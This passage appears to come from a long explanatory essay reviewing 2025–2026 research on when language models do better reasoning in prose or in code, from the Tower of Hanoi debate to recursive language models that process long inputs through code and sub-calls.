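In 2025, researchers argued over whether failures on long tasks show that models can't reason or only that they make slips. Much of the argument concerned the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. If moves were independent, the chance of a perfect solution would be:

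| Disks | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to list every move and couldn't run code. They did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less scratch work, although they hadn't reached their length limit. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning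 and in following exact steps.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, asked for a program instead of a list. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, could write a function in the language Lua that solved the puzzle with 15 disks, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen reported very high accuracy but ran too few trials for a firm figure. In Python, such a function can be this short:

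```python
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print("Move disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)
```

To move 15 disks, the function moves the top 14 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the 14 back on top of it. It moves the 14 the same way, and so on down to a single disk. Running it prints all 32,767 moves.

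Lawsen also argued that long solutions might not fit in the models' output. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit is enough for 12 or 13 disks, so it can't explain a collapse at eight. Lawsen's corrected version acknowledged this but suggested that models sometimes ended their answers before reaching the limit. A stronger objection concerned River Crossing, another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people share a small boat. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the models had received zero for not solving those cases.

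Others gave the models tools. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, attributed the collapse to the test conditions, and The Decoder reports that models with tools solved harder puzzles in the paper's experiments. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, found that reasoning models with tools outperformed models without extended reasoning at various levels of difficulty.

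Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response. They dropped the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks and the River Crossing results with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so writing one may only require memory. They wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps, and a tool would do that for them. They also asked how a model that can't follow steps reliably could be expected to write complex code. Results from Tong and colleagues suggest that a model can write a correct program even when it can't reliably follow the steps, since their models wrote a correct program nearly three times as often as they reached the right answer by tracing one.

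Later work supports the view that models failed at the Tower of Hanoi mainly because they made mistakes carrying out the steps. Raju and Netrapalli gave models a simple rule for choosing each move and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, in line with their error formula. If the difficulty is in carrying out the steps, there's no reason to expect a supplied algorithm to help. Shojaee and colleagues had found that it didn't help and took this as a sign of weak reasoning.

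Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, then solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without having a program compute the moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model. Each call gave the model only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned one new move and the resulting position. They repeated each call until one answer led every other by three votes, discarding replies that were too long or in the wrong format because these were more likely to be wrong.

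Voting works well here because it sharply cuts the error rate. If a single reply is right with probability *p* and there is only one possible wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³). With *p* = 0.999, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so a million steps would all succeed about 99.9% of the time. This again assumes independent errors, and a few steps were unusually hard, including one that needed 18 rounds. But the result shows that short inputs and repeated checks can make execution reliable without an interpreter, although this takes millions of model calls for a job that five lines of Python can do.

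Slips don't explain all of the original paper's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11. It also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten, which wouldn't be expected if its error rate were constant. The exchange showed that failing to list thousands of moves is poor evidence that a model doesn't know the method, but it didn't explain why models failed on some short puzzles, where the hard part is finding a plan.

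### What running code puts within reach

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove two results about what a model can do only with an interpreter.

Lin and Xu's first result concerns outputs that a model has a realistic chance of producing. They imagine a function that assigns a random string of *m* bits to every input, and a tool that can look up the string. A model without the tool has to guess, and is right with probability 1/2ᵐ. Whatever minimum probability above zero counts as realistic, a long enough string makes the chance of a correct guess smaller than that. A model with the tool can still produce any output it could produce without it, because it can choose not to use the tool. But the proof relies on a function that nobody could compute by reasoning, so it has little bearing on ordinary arithmetic, which a model can do in prose.

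The second result is more practical and concerns how many tokens a method needs. As with the twelve thousand invoices, prose grows with the job while a loop stays the same length. So for any limit on tokens, some problems are too large to work through in prose while the program still fits. At 10 tokens per move, listing the solution for 20 disks would take over 10 million tokens, about ten times the context window of Claude Fable 5.2, while the function above would stay the same length. Lin and Xu count the interpreter's output towards the limit too, so this advantage disappears if the program prints every move back into the context window. To keep the advantage, the program has to return something short or save the full result elsewhere.

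Both results describe only what is possible, so Lin and Xu also ran an experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B to use Python through reinforcement learning and compared it with a text-only model on 512 hard maths problems, allowing 256 attempts at each. On 15.4% of the problems, only the model with Python found a solution, and on 1.8%, only the text-only model did.

Both percentages are out of all 512 problems. The text-only model appears to have been Qwen3-8B without the extra training, so some of the gain may come from that training.

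The model with Python was still about 9 percentage points ahead on the problems that depended most on mathematical insight, so the benefit wasn't limited to problems that suit a standard algorithm. Like the model that Cheng and colleagues trained, it sometimes used code to explore a problem and changed its approach after seeing the output. Tong and colleagues ran each program only once and didn't show the model the result, so none of their 31-point gain came from using an interpreter this way.

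## When does prose do better than a program?

Prose does better when a model can't turn the question into a program that computes the answer, either because no such program exists, as with a question about tone, or because the model writes it badly. Tong and colleagues found a large advantage for running code, but they tested only tasks with exact algorithms. On wider mixtures of tasks, prose does better often enough that researchers have built several methods for choosing between the two.

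### What a task needs for code to help

A program helps if the model can reliably extract the facts it needs, can state a procedure that leads from those facts to the answer, and can get the answer by running that procedure. The invoice question meets all three conditions.

Code often fails to extract the right information from pictures. *Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to name the colour of a small shiny object, identified in the question by its position among other objects. The procedure of finding the object and reporting its colour is easy to state, but the model wrote a program to crop the image at guessed coordinates and measure the colour there. The program stopped with an error because the image file it tried to open didn't exist. The model would have done better to look at the picture directly and use code only on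 a list of the objects it saw.

A sarcastic message about a toaster ("Lovely. It broke on day two") is easy to copy into a program, but no rule for detecting sarcasm covers every case. A program could search for words such as "broke", but it would then miss a sarcastic complaint about a lid that doesn't fit.

Sometimes the facts and the procedure are both clear, but running the procedure never produces the answer. Suppose we ask whether n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. A program that tests the numbers one by one will never finish. A short argument in prose answers the question. The expression equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), and among any three consecutive numbers one is divisible by 3 and at least one is even, so the product is always divisible by 6.

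Even questions on the same subject can differ in how well they suit a program. Stein and colleagues had a language model judge whether each question in 30 collections could be solved by a program that does real computation. In four sets of competition maths problems, the proportions it judged solvable this way were 99.5%, 83.5%, 41.0% and 30.5%. A fixed rule such as "use code for maths" would therefore often be wrong.

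### Code can lose even where a program would work

Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, chose 14 tasks that code can solve, including multiplication, logic puzzles and planning for robots. They ran six models on them, although o1-preview attempted only five of the tasks. GPT-4o's results show how much the better method varied:

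| Task | Told to use prose | Told to use code |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying numbers | 38% | 100% |
| Working out dates | 88% | 64% |
| BoxLift, a planning puzzle | 57% | 30% |
| Game of 24 | 23% | 5% |

To compare methods across tasks, the researchers divided each score by the best score any method achieved on that task, then averaged the results. By this measure, GPT-4o scored 79.9 with prose and 80.3 with code, so the two did about equally well overall.

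One reason for the losses is that some programs are hard to write. A planning program has to check constraints, search for a good plan and simulate the result, and a mistake in any part can ruin the plan. The researchers also suggest that code restricts how a model reasons, which might explain the result on dates, but they didn't test this separately.

The Game of 24 had a different problem. The player must use arithmetic to make 24 from given numbers, and a short program can try every combination. But models told simply to use code often wrote programs that checked only a guess or two. When the researchers added longer instructions from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, GPT-4o's score rose to 88%. A low score with code can therefore reflect the kind of program the prompt encourages.

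Models can also choose badly when left to decide between prose and code. With OpenAI's Code Interpreter available, GPT-4o correctly multiplied small numbers in prose and very large ones in code. It made mistakes on numbers in between, often because it used prose when the numbers were already too large for it. The weaker GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code at smaller numbers and got every multiplication right.

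Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues tried three ways to improve the choice between code and prose. Telling models with Code Interpreter to use code raised GPT-4o's score from 83.5 to 85.7 but lowered the scores of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5. In another method, the model rates its confidence in solving the question each way and uses the one it rates higher. GPT-4o did well with this method, scoring 86.9, but the average over all six models was 69.4, below both always using prose (73.9) and always using code (77.2). Most of the models evidently couldn't predict whether code or prose would work.

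In the remaining method, the model answers once in prose and once in code, then reads both answers and writes a final one, so it doesn't have to predict which will do better. This method averaged 79.5, the best of the ten tested, but it takes at least three model calls per question.

### CodeSteer: a small model that guides a larger one

In their follow-up, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *CodeSteer*, trained a small Llama model to direct GPT-4o. It works in rounds:

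1. The small model reads the question and tells GPT-4o to use code or prose.
2. GPT-4o gives a complete answer, and software runs any code in it.
3. A script looks for loops, searches and similar features in the code, and scores its complexity. This helps to catch programs that only check a guess.
4. GPT-4o writes and runs another program to check its answer.
5. The small model reads the results and either accepts the answer or gives new guidance, which may include switching method.

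The researchers trained the small model first on 12,000 sequences of guidance and answers that had ended correctly, then on 5,500 pairs in which one piece of guidance had led to better results than the other. A correct final answer in round *i* earned 15 − *i* points and a wrong one earned −*i*, so the training favoured guidance that led quickly to a correct answer.

On 37 tasks, CodeSteer raised GPT-4o's normalised score from 53.3 to 86.4. A model trained to choose only once between code and prose raised the score to 77.9, so most of the improvement came from a single good choice. CodeSteer's checks and second attempts added the rest. On the nine tasks that CodeSteer's small model hadn't trained on, the score rose from 34.5 to 81.3.

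These gains probably overstate what most users would see, because the researchers picked tasks that GPT-4o found difficult, and many of them suit code well. On Sudoku, GPT-4o scored 0% in prose and 100% in code. Even so, prose beat code on 14 of the 37 tasks when the model reasoned step by step in both cases. Four of those differences were five points or less, but on a puzzle about arranging items in a line, GPT-4o scored 84% in prose and 60% in code.

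### PIPS: ten questions before starting

Stein and colleagues make the choice separately for every question, with a method called Per-Instance Program Synthesis, or PIPS. Before the model starts work, it estimates ten probabilities:

1. Simple code can express the whole solution.
2. The first version of the program will run without debugging.
3. A systematic method, such as trying every possibility, will find the answer.
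4. Code can represent all the variables and conditions.
5. Rules, formulas or data can capture the background knowledge.
6. Code will avoid invented steps better than prose.
7. The problem involves arithmetic or data handling that prose would get wrong.
8. The problem has special cases that prose might overlook.
9. A fixed algorithm will be more reliable than intuition.
10. Overall, code will be more reliable than prose.

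A simple statistical model then combines the ten estimates. It multiplies each estimate *p* by a weight *w*, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability that code is the better choice:

1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*₁₀*p*₁₀))

The researchers set the weights using 20% of the questions, for which they knew whether code or prose had worked. The most useful estimates for o4-mini were the first two, about whether the program would be easy to write and run. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, they were the fifth and sixth. A version that needs no training uses only the tenth estimate.

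If PIPS chooses prose, the model reasons in the usual way. If it chooses code, the model first puts the relevant facts in a structured list, then writes a program that takes the list as input. A language model checks the program and its output for faults, such as an answer written into the code instead of computed, and the first model revises its work up to 30 times.

PIPS can choose differently even within one collection of questions about sorting words. It chose code to sort a list with the letters c and m moved to the end of the alphabet, but prose to find the step containing the first mistake in somebody's reasoning about how to sort a list. It made the same choices for all three models.

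The choice between prose and code matters only when one method would succeed and the other would fail, which happened on 24.8% of the questions. In those cases, PIPS chose correctly for Gemini 65.3% of the time. Choosing at random would be correct 50% of the time, so the model's estimates contain useful information, but PIPS still got about 9% of all the questions wrong by choosing the wrong method.

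Stein and colleagues average scores using a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. On the collections where most questions suited a program, Gemini scored 7.9 with prose, 9.4 with Program of Thoughts and 21.7 with PIPS. On the other collections, prose scored highest at 19.9, and Program of Thoughts scored 16.6. PIPS scored 15.1 when it had to write a program every time and 18.4 when it could choose whether to write one.

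o4-mini was an exception. It scored slightly higher with Program of Thoughts than with prose even on the collections that didn't suit code (29.1 against 26.7). Most of those programs did no real computing, however, so this says little about whether computation helped.

### A few good examples can matter more than the interpreter

Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, leave the choice to the model but first show it examples of good choices. Their method, CodeAdapt, uses the same loop as CodeAct. It finds its own examples from five practice problems per task:

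1. The model attempts each problem six times and may retry when an attempt falls short.
2. Software keeps the three best attempts at each problem.
3. The model tries the other four problems with each kept attempt as an example.
4. The two attempts that help most, taken from different problems, become the examples for the real test.

The third step is there because a lucky guess can be correct without teaching anything useful. The researchers tested four ordinary models on eight tasks and compared them with related reasoning models, which developers had trained to reason at length in prose. The averages over the four pairs include these:

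| Task | Ordinary model, prose | With interpreter | With interpreter and examples | Reasoning model, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, questions about stories | 56.2 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Correcting typos | 52.3 | 46.9 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Countdown, a number puzzle | 39.7 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| AIME maths | 35.0 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
| All eight tasks | 46.6 | 48.3 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

An interpreter alone barely improved the models' overall average and lowered their scores on several tasks. Countdown is a search problem that suits code well, so the models apparently used the interpreter badly. They did far better once they had examples.

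The comparison with reasoning models in the paper's title is less informative about code, because only the ordinary models had an interpreter and examples. Zhang and colleagues ran a fairer test by giving two of the ordinary models examples of prose reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 47.6 with plain prose, 53.5 with prose examples and 68.0 with CodeAdapt, but it corrected typos better with prose examples (82.2) than with CodeAdapt (72.4).

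With CodeAdapt, Gemini adjusted its use of code to the task. About 80% of its reasoning on logic puzzles was in code, compared with about 20% on AIME and 10% on a task about choosing unrelated words. It rarely used code for the stories.

### Newer models still choose poorly

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and other models on maths questions, first without Python and then with the option to use it. A question counted as simple if a model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without Python. On the GSM8K word problems, the six strongest models used Python almost as often on simple questions (0.53 times per question) as on hard ones (0.58). With Python available, their average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on simple questions and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on hard ones.

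Both changes partly result from how the researchers sorted the questions. Even without Python, a model would tend to do worse in the second test on questions where it was lucky in the first, and better on those where it was unlucky. Combining the two groups avoids this problem. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy falls from 95.3% to 91.5%, and Gemini 3's from 85.2% to 83.0%.

Running code may not have caused these losses. GPT-5.2 used Python only once per ten simple questions, yet its score on them fell by more than four points. The new instructions may have disrupted its reasoning, as Cheng, Zhang and colleagues suggested for Qwen3. Some of the other figures look unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only about 36% of these school problems right without Python, far below the 65.6% that Codex scored in 2022, so the test may have misread its answers.

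Zeng and colleagues also give a formula for when a tool is worth using:

*P*(right with tool) − *P*(right without) > (λ/*R*) × (extra cost of the tool)

*R* is the value of a right answer and λ is the weight on cost. If a right answer is worth $1 and running code costs an extra cent, code is worth using when it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point. Training that rewards only correct answers sets λ to zero, so even a tiny improvement justifies another call. In one such training run, a small Qwen model went from 2.2 rounds of tool use per problem to 6.8. Later, deducting 0.05 points per call from correct answers cut its average on three tests from 5.1 rounds to 1.7, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

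Asking a model to use tools sparingly can make it skip calls it needs as well as unnecessary ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, which tested six openly available models on calculation, factual questions and following long procedures, with a suitable tool for each. Asking the models to consider first whether they needed a tool helped some but harmed others. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described the calls it planned to make but never made them.

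Yet the models do seem to contain information about whether they need a tool. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity just before it began to answer. Given one task that the model could solve alone and one that it couldn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. It may partly have learned which kinds of task the model usually fails, although it also worked among tasks of similar difficulty. When the researchers used the classifier to choose the opening sentence of each reply, such as a statement that no tool was needed, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

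### Should code be the default?

Supporters of reasoning in code by default point out that software can run and check a program's steps. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that when a model reasons only in prose, the surrounding software has little chance to verify intermediate results or save them for later. Zhang and colleagues propose that the model plan and interpret in prose, and leave exact calculation, search and checking to code.

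The opposing argument is that a program has nothing useful to compute when the question is about meaning. If a model has to write one anyway, it will either invent a brittle rule or reason in prose and hard-code the answer. Stein and colleagues conclude that the model should skip the program for such questions, with no loss of accuracy or clarity.

Most of the evidence against code comes from tests that required models to write a program, while Zhang and colleagues made code optional. Making code optional avoids much of the harm, but the results for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 suggest that even offering an interpreter can lower a model's score.

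Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, tested seven models on six kinds of task outside programming. Each model was tested both answering directly and working in a sandbox, where it could run code, store files and use the internet. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, mostly did worse in the sandbox. The other six did better there in 32 of 36 comparisons. GPT-5 rose from 87.8% to 97.9% on maths, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 59.3% to 72.0% on following detailed instructions.

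Code can help with a writing task. One of those instructions was to write three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. The model drafted the sentences itself and used Python to count characters and find repeated words.

Some of the gains depended on internet access as well as code. In one chemistry problem, the model downloaded software that converts chemical names into structures. The sandbox helped least in biomedicine, possibly because those questions depend more on knowledge than on calculation. Four of the six larger models gained between 1 and 4 points there, while GPT-5 lost 6.8 and Kimi K2 lost 5.0.

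## How does a model use code on an input too long to read at once?

The model leaves the input in a file or a variable and writes code that reads it piece by piece. If the answer depends on a few passages, the code can search for them and print only those. If it depends on the meaning of every line, the code has to pass each piece to a language model in a separate call and combine the replies.

### Keeping the input outside the context window

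Context offloading means keeping a long input in a file or variable that the model inspects through code. The context window then holds only the question, a note about where the input is, and whatever the code prints. A CodeAct agent also runs code in a loop, but it normally starts with the whole input in its context window.

In one run that Belcak and colleagues recorded, a model had to translate a sentence from Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, using a grammar book of about a million characters. The model searched the book for a word from the sentence with `grep`, a command that finds a word or pattern in a file, and then printed the 36 lines around a match. The search covered all 19,000 lines of the book, but only a few entered the context window.

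This worked because the book contained the word the model was looking for. But in a pile of customer messages, no single word marks every annoyed customer. The model could print the messages and read them a few pages at a time, but they would gradually fill its context window. Most agent software deals with a full window by compaction, in which the model summarizes its work so far and continues with only the summary. The model then loses any detail the summary leaves out, unless it rereads the original messages.

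### The recursive language model

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, combined context offloading with code that can itself call a language model. They published the paper in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. In a recursive language model, or RLM, the model that writes the code is called the root, and the calls its code makes are sub-calls. A run goes like this:

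1. Software starts Python and stores the entire input in a variable named `context`. It also provides a function, `llm_query`, that sends a piece of text to a language model and returns the reply.
2. The root receives the question and a short description of the input, such as its length and its first few words.
3. The root writes code, which can print parts of `context`, cut it into pieces or pass pieces to `llm_query`. Python runs the code and keeps all its variables.
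4. The software adds the code to the root's context window, along with the beginning of whatever the code printed. It cuts off the rest.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the root names a variable as its final answer, and the software returns the contents of that variable.

Cutting off the output in step 4 stops the root from filling its own window by printing the input. It also roughly limits the length of a run. If each turn adds at most *c* tokens and the window holds *K*, the root gets about *K*/*c* turns. GPT-5's window in these experiments was 272,000 tokens, so at 2,000 tokens per turn the root would get about 136 turns.

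The root model can make thousands of sub-calls with one short loop, so their number isn't limited by how much text it can write. In many earlier systems, a model could also hand work to other models, but it had to write out each request itself, so a thousand requests would take a thousand pieces of text. The root can also return a variable as its answer, which allows the answer to be far longer than anything it could write itself.

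RLMs are called "recursive" because a sub-call can also be an RLM, with its own Python and its own sub-calls. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab call the number of levels the depth. At depth 0, the root has code but no sub-calls. At depth 1, its sub-calls go to an ordinary model. At higher depths, sub-calls can be RLMs.

### Sorting 10,000 messages

Suppose a shop has 10,000 customer messages of about 30 tokens each and wants to know how many are about refunds. Together they come to 300,000 tokens, slightly too many for GPT-5's window. An RLM might first print a few messages to see how the file is laid out, then run this:

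```python
messages = context.split("\n")
labels = []
for i in range(0, len(messages), 50):
    batch = "\n".join(messages[i:i + 50])
    reply = llm_query("Write the topic of each message on its own line: "
                      "refund, delivery, fault or other.\n" + batch)
    labels += reply.split("\n")
print(len(labels))
answer = labels.count("refund")
```

The loop makes 200 sub-calls, each of which receives 50 messages (about 1,500 tokens) plus the instruction. The root receives only the number of labels. If a sub-call skipped a message, the program would print 9999 instead of 10000, and the root could look for the faulty batch. Python does the counting at the end.

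As in Chain of Code, a model judges meaning while Python keeps track of the results. Together, the sub-calls still read all 300,000 tokens, but each one reads only a short text, so context rot shouldn't reduce accuracy. Larger batches would require fewer calls but make each one harder.

The count is only as good as the labels. Suppose the sub-calls miss 2% of the refund messages and wrongly label 2% of the others as refunds. With *T* real refund messages, the program's total will be about 0.98*T* + 0.02(10,000 − *T*):

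| Real refund messages | Correctly labelled | Wrongly added | Program's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 196 | 196 | 392 |
| 3,000 | 2,940 | 140 | 3,080 |
| 5,000 | 4,900 | 100 | 5,000 |

With 3,000 real refund messages, the total is less than 3% too high. With only 200, it is almost double the true figure, because the sub-calls also wrongly count about 200 of the other 9,800 messages as refunds. The total of 5,000 is right only because the missed refunds and the false ones cancel out. If the errors are independent, chance shifts the total by only about 14 either way, so repeating the count with equally error-prone sub-calls would give much the same wrong answer.

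A wrong label changes the count by one, so these errors do less damage than mistakes in a long calculation, where one wrong step can make every later step wrong. A 2% error rate usually wouldn't change the answer to a question such as whether refunds are more common than deliveries, unless the two counts were close. The labels also stay in a variable, where someone could check a sample of them.

### How well it worked with GPT-5

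Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested RLMs with GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for sub-calls. They used four main tasks:

- CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of program files.
- BrowseComp-Plus has questions that require facts from several documents. The researchers used 150 questions and supplied 1,000 documents with each.
- OOLONG gives the model a list of thousands of short general-knowledge questions. Each belongs to one of six categories, such as places or people, but the list doesn't say which. A typical task is to decide which of two categories is more common. The researchers used 50 tasks.
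- OOLONG-Pairs uses the same kind of list, with the ID of the user who asked each question. The model must list every pair of users that meets a condition, such as both having asked about a place or an abbreviation. It has 20 tasks, and the score falls for both missing and wrong pairs.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
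| GPT-5 reading directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 0 to 91.3, but GPT-5 scored 0 because the documents didn't fit in its window. Some of the CodeQA inputs were also too long. The OOLONG lists did fit, so OOLONG is a better test of whether an RLM handles text better than a model that reads it directly. The RLM gained 12 points there, or six of the 50 tasks.

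Of the tasks whose inputs all fitted in GPT-5's window, OOLONG-Pairs showed the largest improvement, although its inputs were the shortest. I think this is mainly because its answers are long. In one recorded run, 131 users met the condition, which makes 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs. A model answering directly would have to write out every pair, whereas a program can produce them with two nested loops. The task requires far fewer judgements, since the list in that run had only 787 questions to categorise. Even without sub-calls, the RLM scored 43.9. Labelling errors matter slightly more here than in a simple count, because a pair is lost if either user is missed. If the labels wrongly exclude 2% of the users, about 4% of the pairs disappear.

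Ordinary coding agents also did well when the input was in a file. OpenCode, an openly available coding agent, scored higher than the depth-1 RLM on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus when both used GPT-5. With the input pasted into its prompt instead, OpenCode scored only 18.0 on CodeQA and 0.0 on BrowseComp-Plus. So for finding information in a large collection, most of the benefit came from context offloading, and sub-calls weren't essential.

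The depth-1 RLM beat OpenCode by four points on OOLONG, or about two tasks, and was far ahead only on OOLONG-Pairs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed a similar pattern when it ran Claude Opus 4.1 with the input in a file. It scored 62.0, 84.0 and 48.0 on the first three tasks and 6.5 on OOLONG-Pairs. These agents may have done badly on OOLONG-Pairs because they had to write out their final answers, while an RLM can return a variable.

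### When code replaces reading with keyword rules

On OOLONG, the RLM without sub-calls scored 36.0, below the 44.0 that GPT-5 got by reading the list directly. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found in individual runs that a model without sub-calls resorted to keyword rules. Such a rule might put every question containing "who" in the category for people. It would miss a question in the data that asks for the name of the child left on a doorstep at the start of the comic strip Gasoline Alley, but the program would still run normally and return a total.

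This is the same problem as writing a rule for sarcasm, but it is harder to notice on a long input. A reader would see at once if the rule missed one of three messages, but when it makes mistakes across thousands, the resulting count can still look plausible.

The evidence for this from GPT-5 alone is fairly weak. Eight points equal four tasks out of 50, and the researchers didn't measure how much of the drop came from keyword rules. Qwen3-Coder, the other main model they tested, improved with code, scoring 36.0 by reading and 43.5 with code but no sub-calls.

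A later experiment makes the result more convincing. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, November 2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on OOLONG lists of about 256,000 tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's score fell from 0.32 when it read the lists directly to 0.14 with code alone, then returned to 0.32 with code and sub-calls.

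Keyword search is useful for finding passages for a model to read. In one BrowseComp-Plus run, GPT-5 was given 1,000 documents and asked who won a beauty pageant held one year at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The root searched for "festival", "beauty pageant" and names it guessed, including *dinengdeng*, a Filipino stew. A sub-call read a promising article from the results and found the winner, and two more sub-calls checked the details. The run cost about 8 cents, although the documents totaled 8.3 million tokens.

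That run also depended on the model knowing enough to guess the stew. If a search term is wrong, the search misses the relevant document, and the model may not find out.

### Costs and failures

RLMs cost more than direct reading on the two OOLONG tasks, where every line matters. On OOLONG, an RLM run with GPT-5 at depth 1 averaged $0.43, compared with $0.14 for reading the list directly. On OOLONG-Pairs, the figures were $0.33 and $0.16. On BrowseComp-Plus, an RLM run averaged $0.99. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab estimated that having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would cost between $1.50 and $2.75, if they fit in its context window.

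The cost of RLM runs varied widely. On OOLONG the standard deviation was $0.85, twice the mean. The typical RLM run was cheaper than the typical direct answer, but a few runs went on for a long time without finding an answer and pushed up the average. The runs were also slow, because the software waited for each sub-call to finish before starting the next.

Qwen3-Coder tended to make far too many sub-calls, with thousands for basic tasks when its instructions didn't warn against it. Even with the warning, it averaged about 500 on the OOLONG tasks it got right. In one of these runs, its code labelled only the first 1,000 of 3,182 questions in the main step, despite an instruction not to estimate. It still answered correctly because the task only asked which of two categories was more common.

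Qwen3-Coder's code also contained more syntax errors than GPT-5's. These are mistakes, such as a missing bracket, that stop Python from running the code. When the sub-calls were RLMs, their code could contain these errors too. The researchers think this explains why extra depth hurt Qwen3-Coder on average. On OOLONG, its score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2, while GPT-5's stayed about the same.

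A model can also fail to return an answer it has already computed. In one $1.12 run on OOLONG-Pairs, Qwen3-Coder labelled the questions with sub-calls, worked out which users qualified and stored the complete list of pairs in a variable. It only had to return that variable, but it started checking its work and then repeated the whole process five times with new sub-calls. When the software finally prompted it for an answer, the model wrote a wrong one itself instead of returning the variable.

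Models often had trouble ending a run correctly. The root had to mark its final answer in a particular way, and models sometimes marked a plan instead. The researchers collected runs from Qwen3-Coder to train a smaller model, and 16% of the turns in those runs used the marker incorrectly. Correcting these mistakes in the training examples made the smaller model much better.

### The same method on long chains of reasoning

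LongCoT-mini is a test made of problems that have short questions but need long solutions, in which later parts depend on the answers to earlier ones. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab gave it to GPT-5.2, with and without an RLM. In some runs they added hints about how to divide up the work.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with hints | RLM | RLM with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 37.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
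| Computer science | 40.4 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 30.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 28.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

The overall score rose from 38.7 to 50.6, but scores in two subjects fell sharply. In mathematics, the RLM without hints solved about a fifth as many problems as GPT-5.2 did on its own. The wording of the hints suggests that, without them, the root had apparently tried to write a program for problems that needed reasoning in prose. The hints included instructions to split each problem into parts, send every part to a sub-call, check the answers and do no mathematics in Python, along with a warning that trying to solve the problems in Python scored close to zero.

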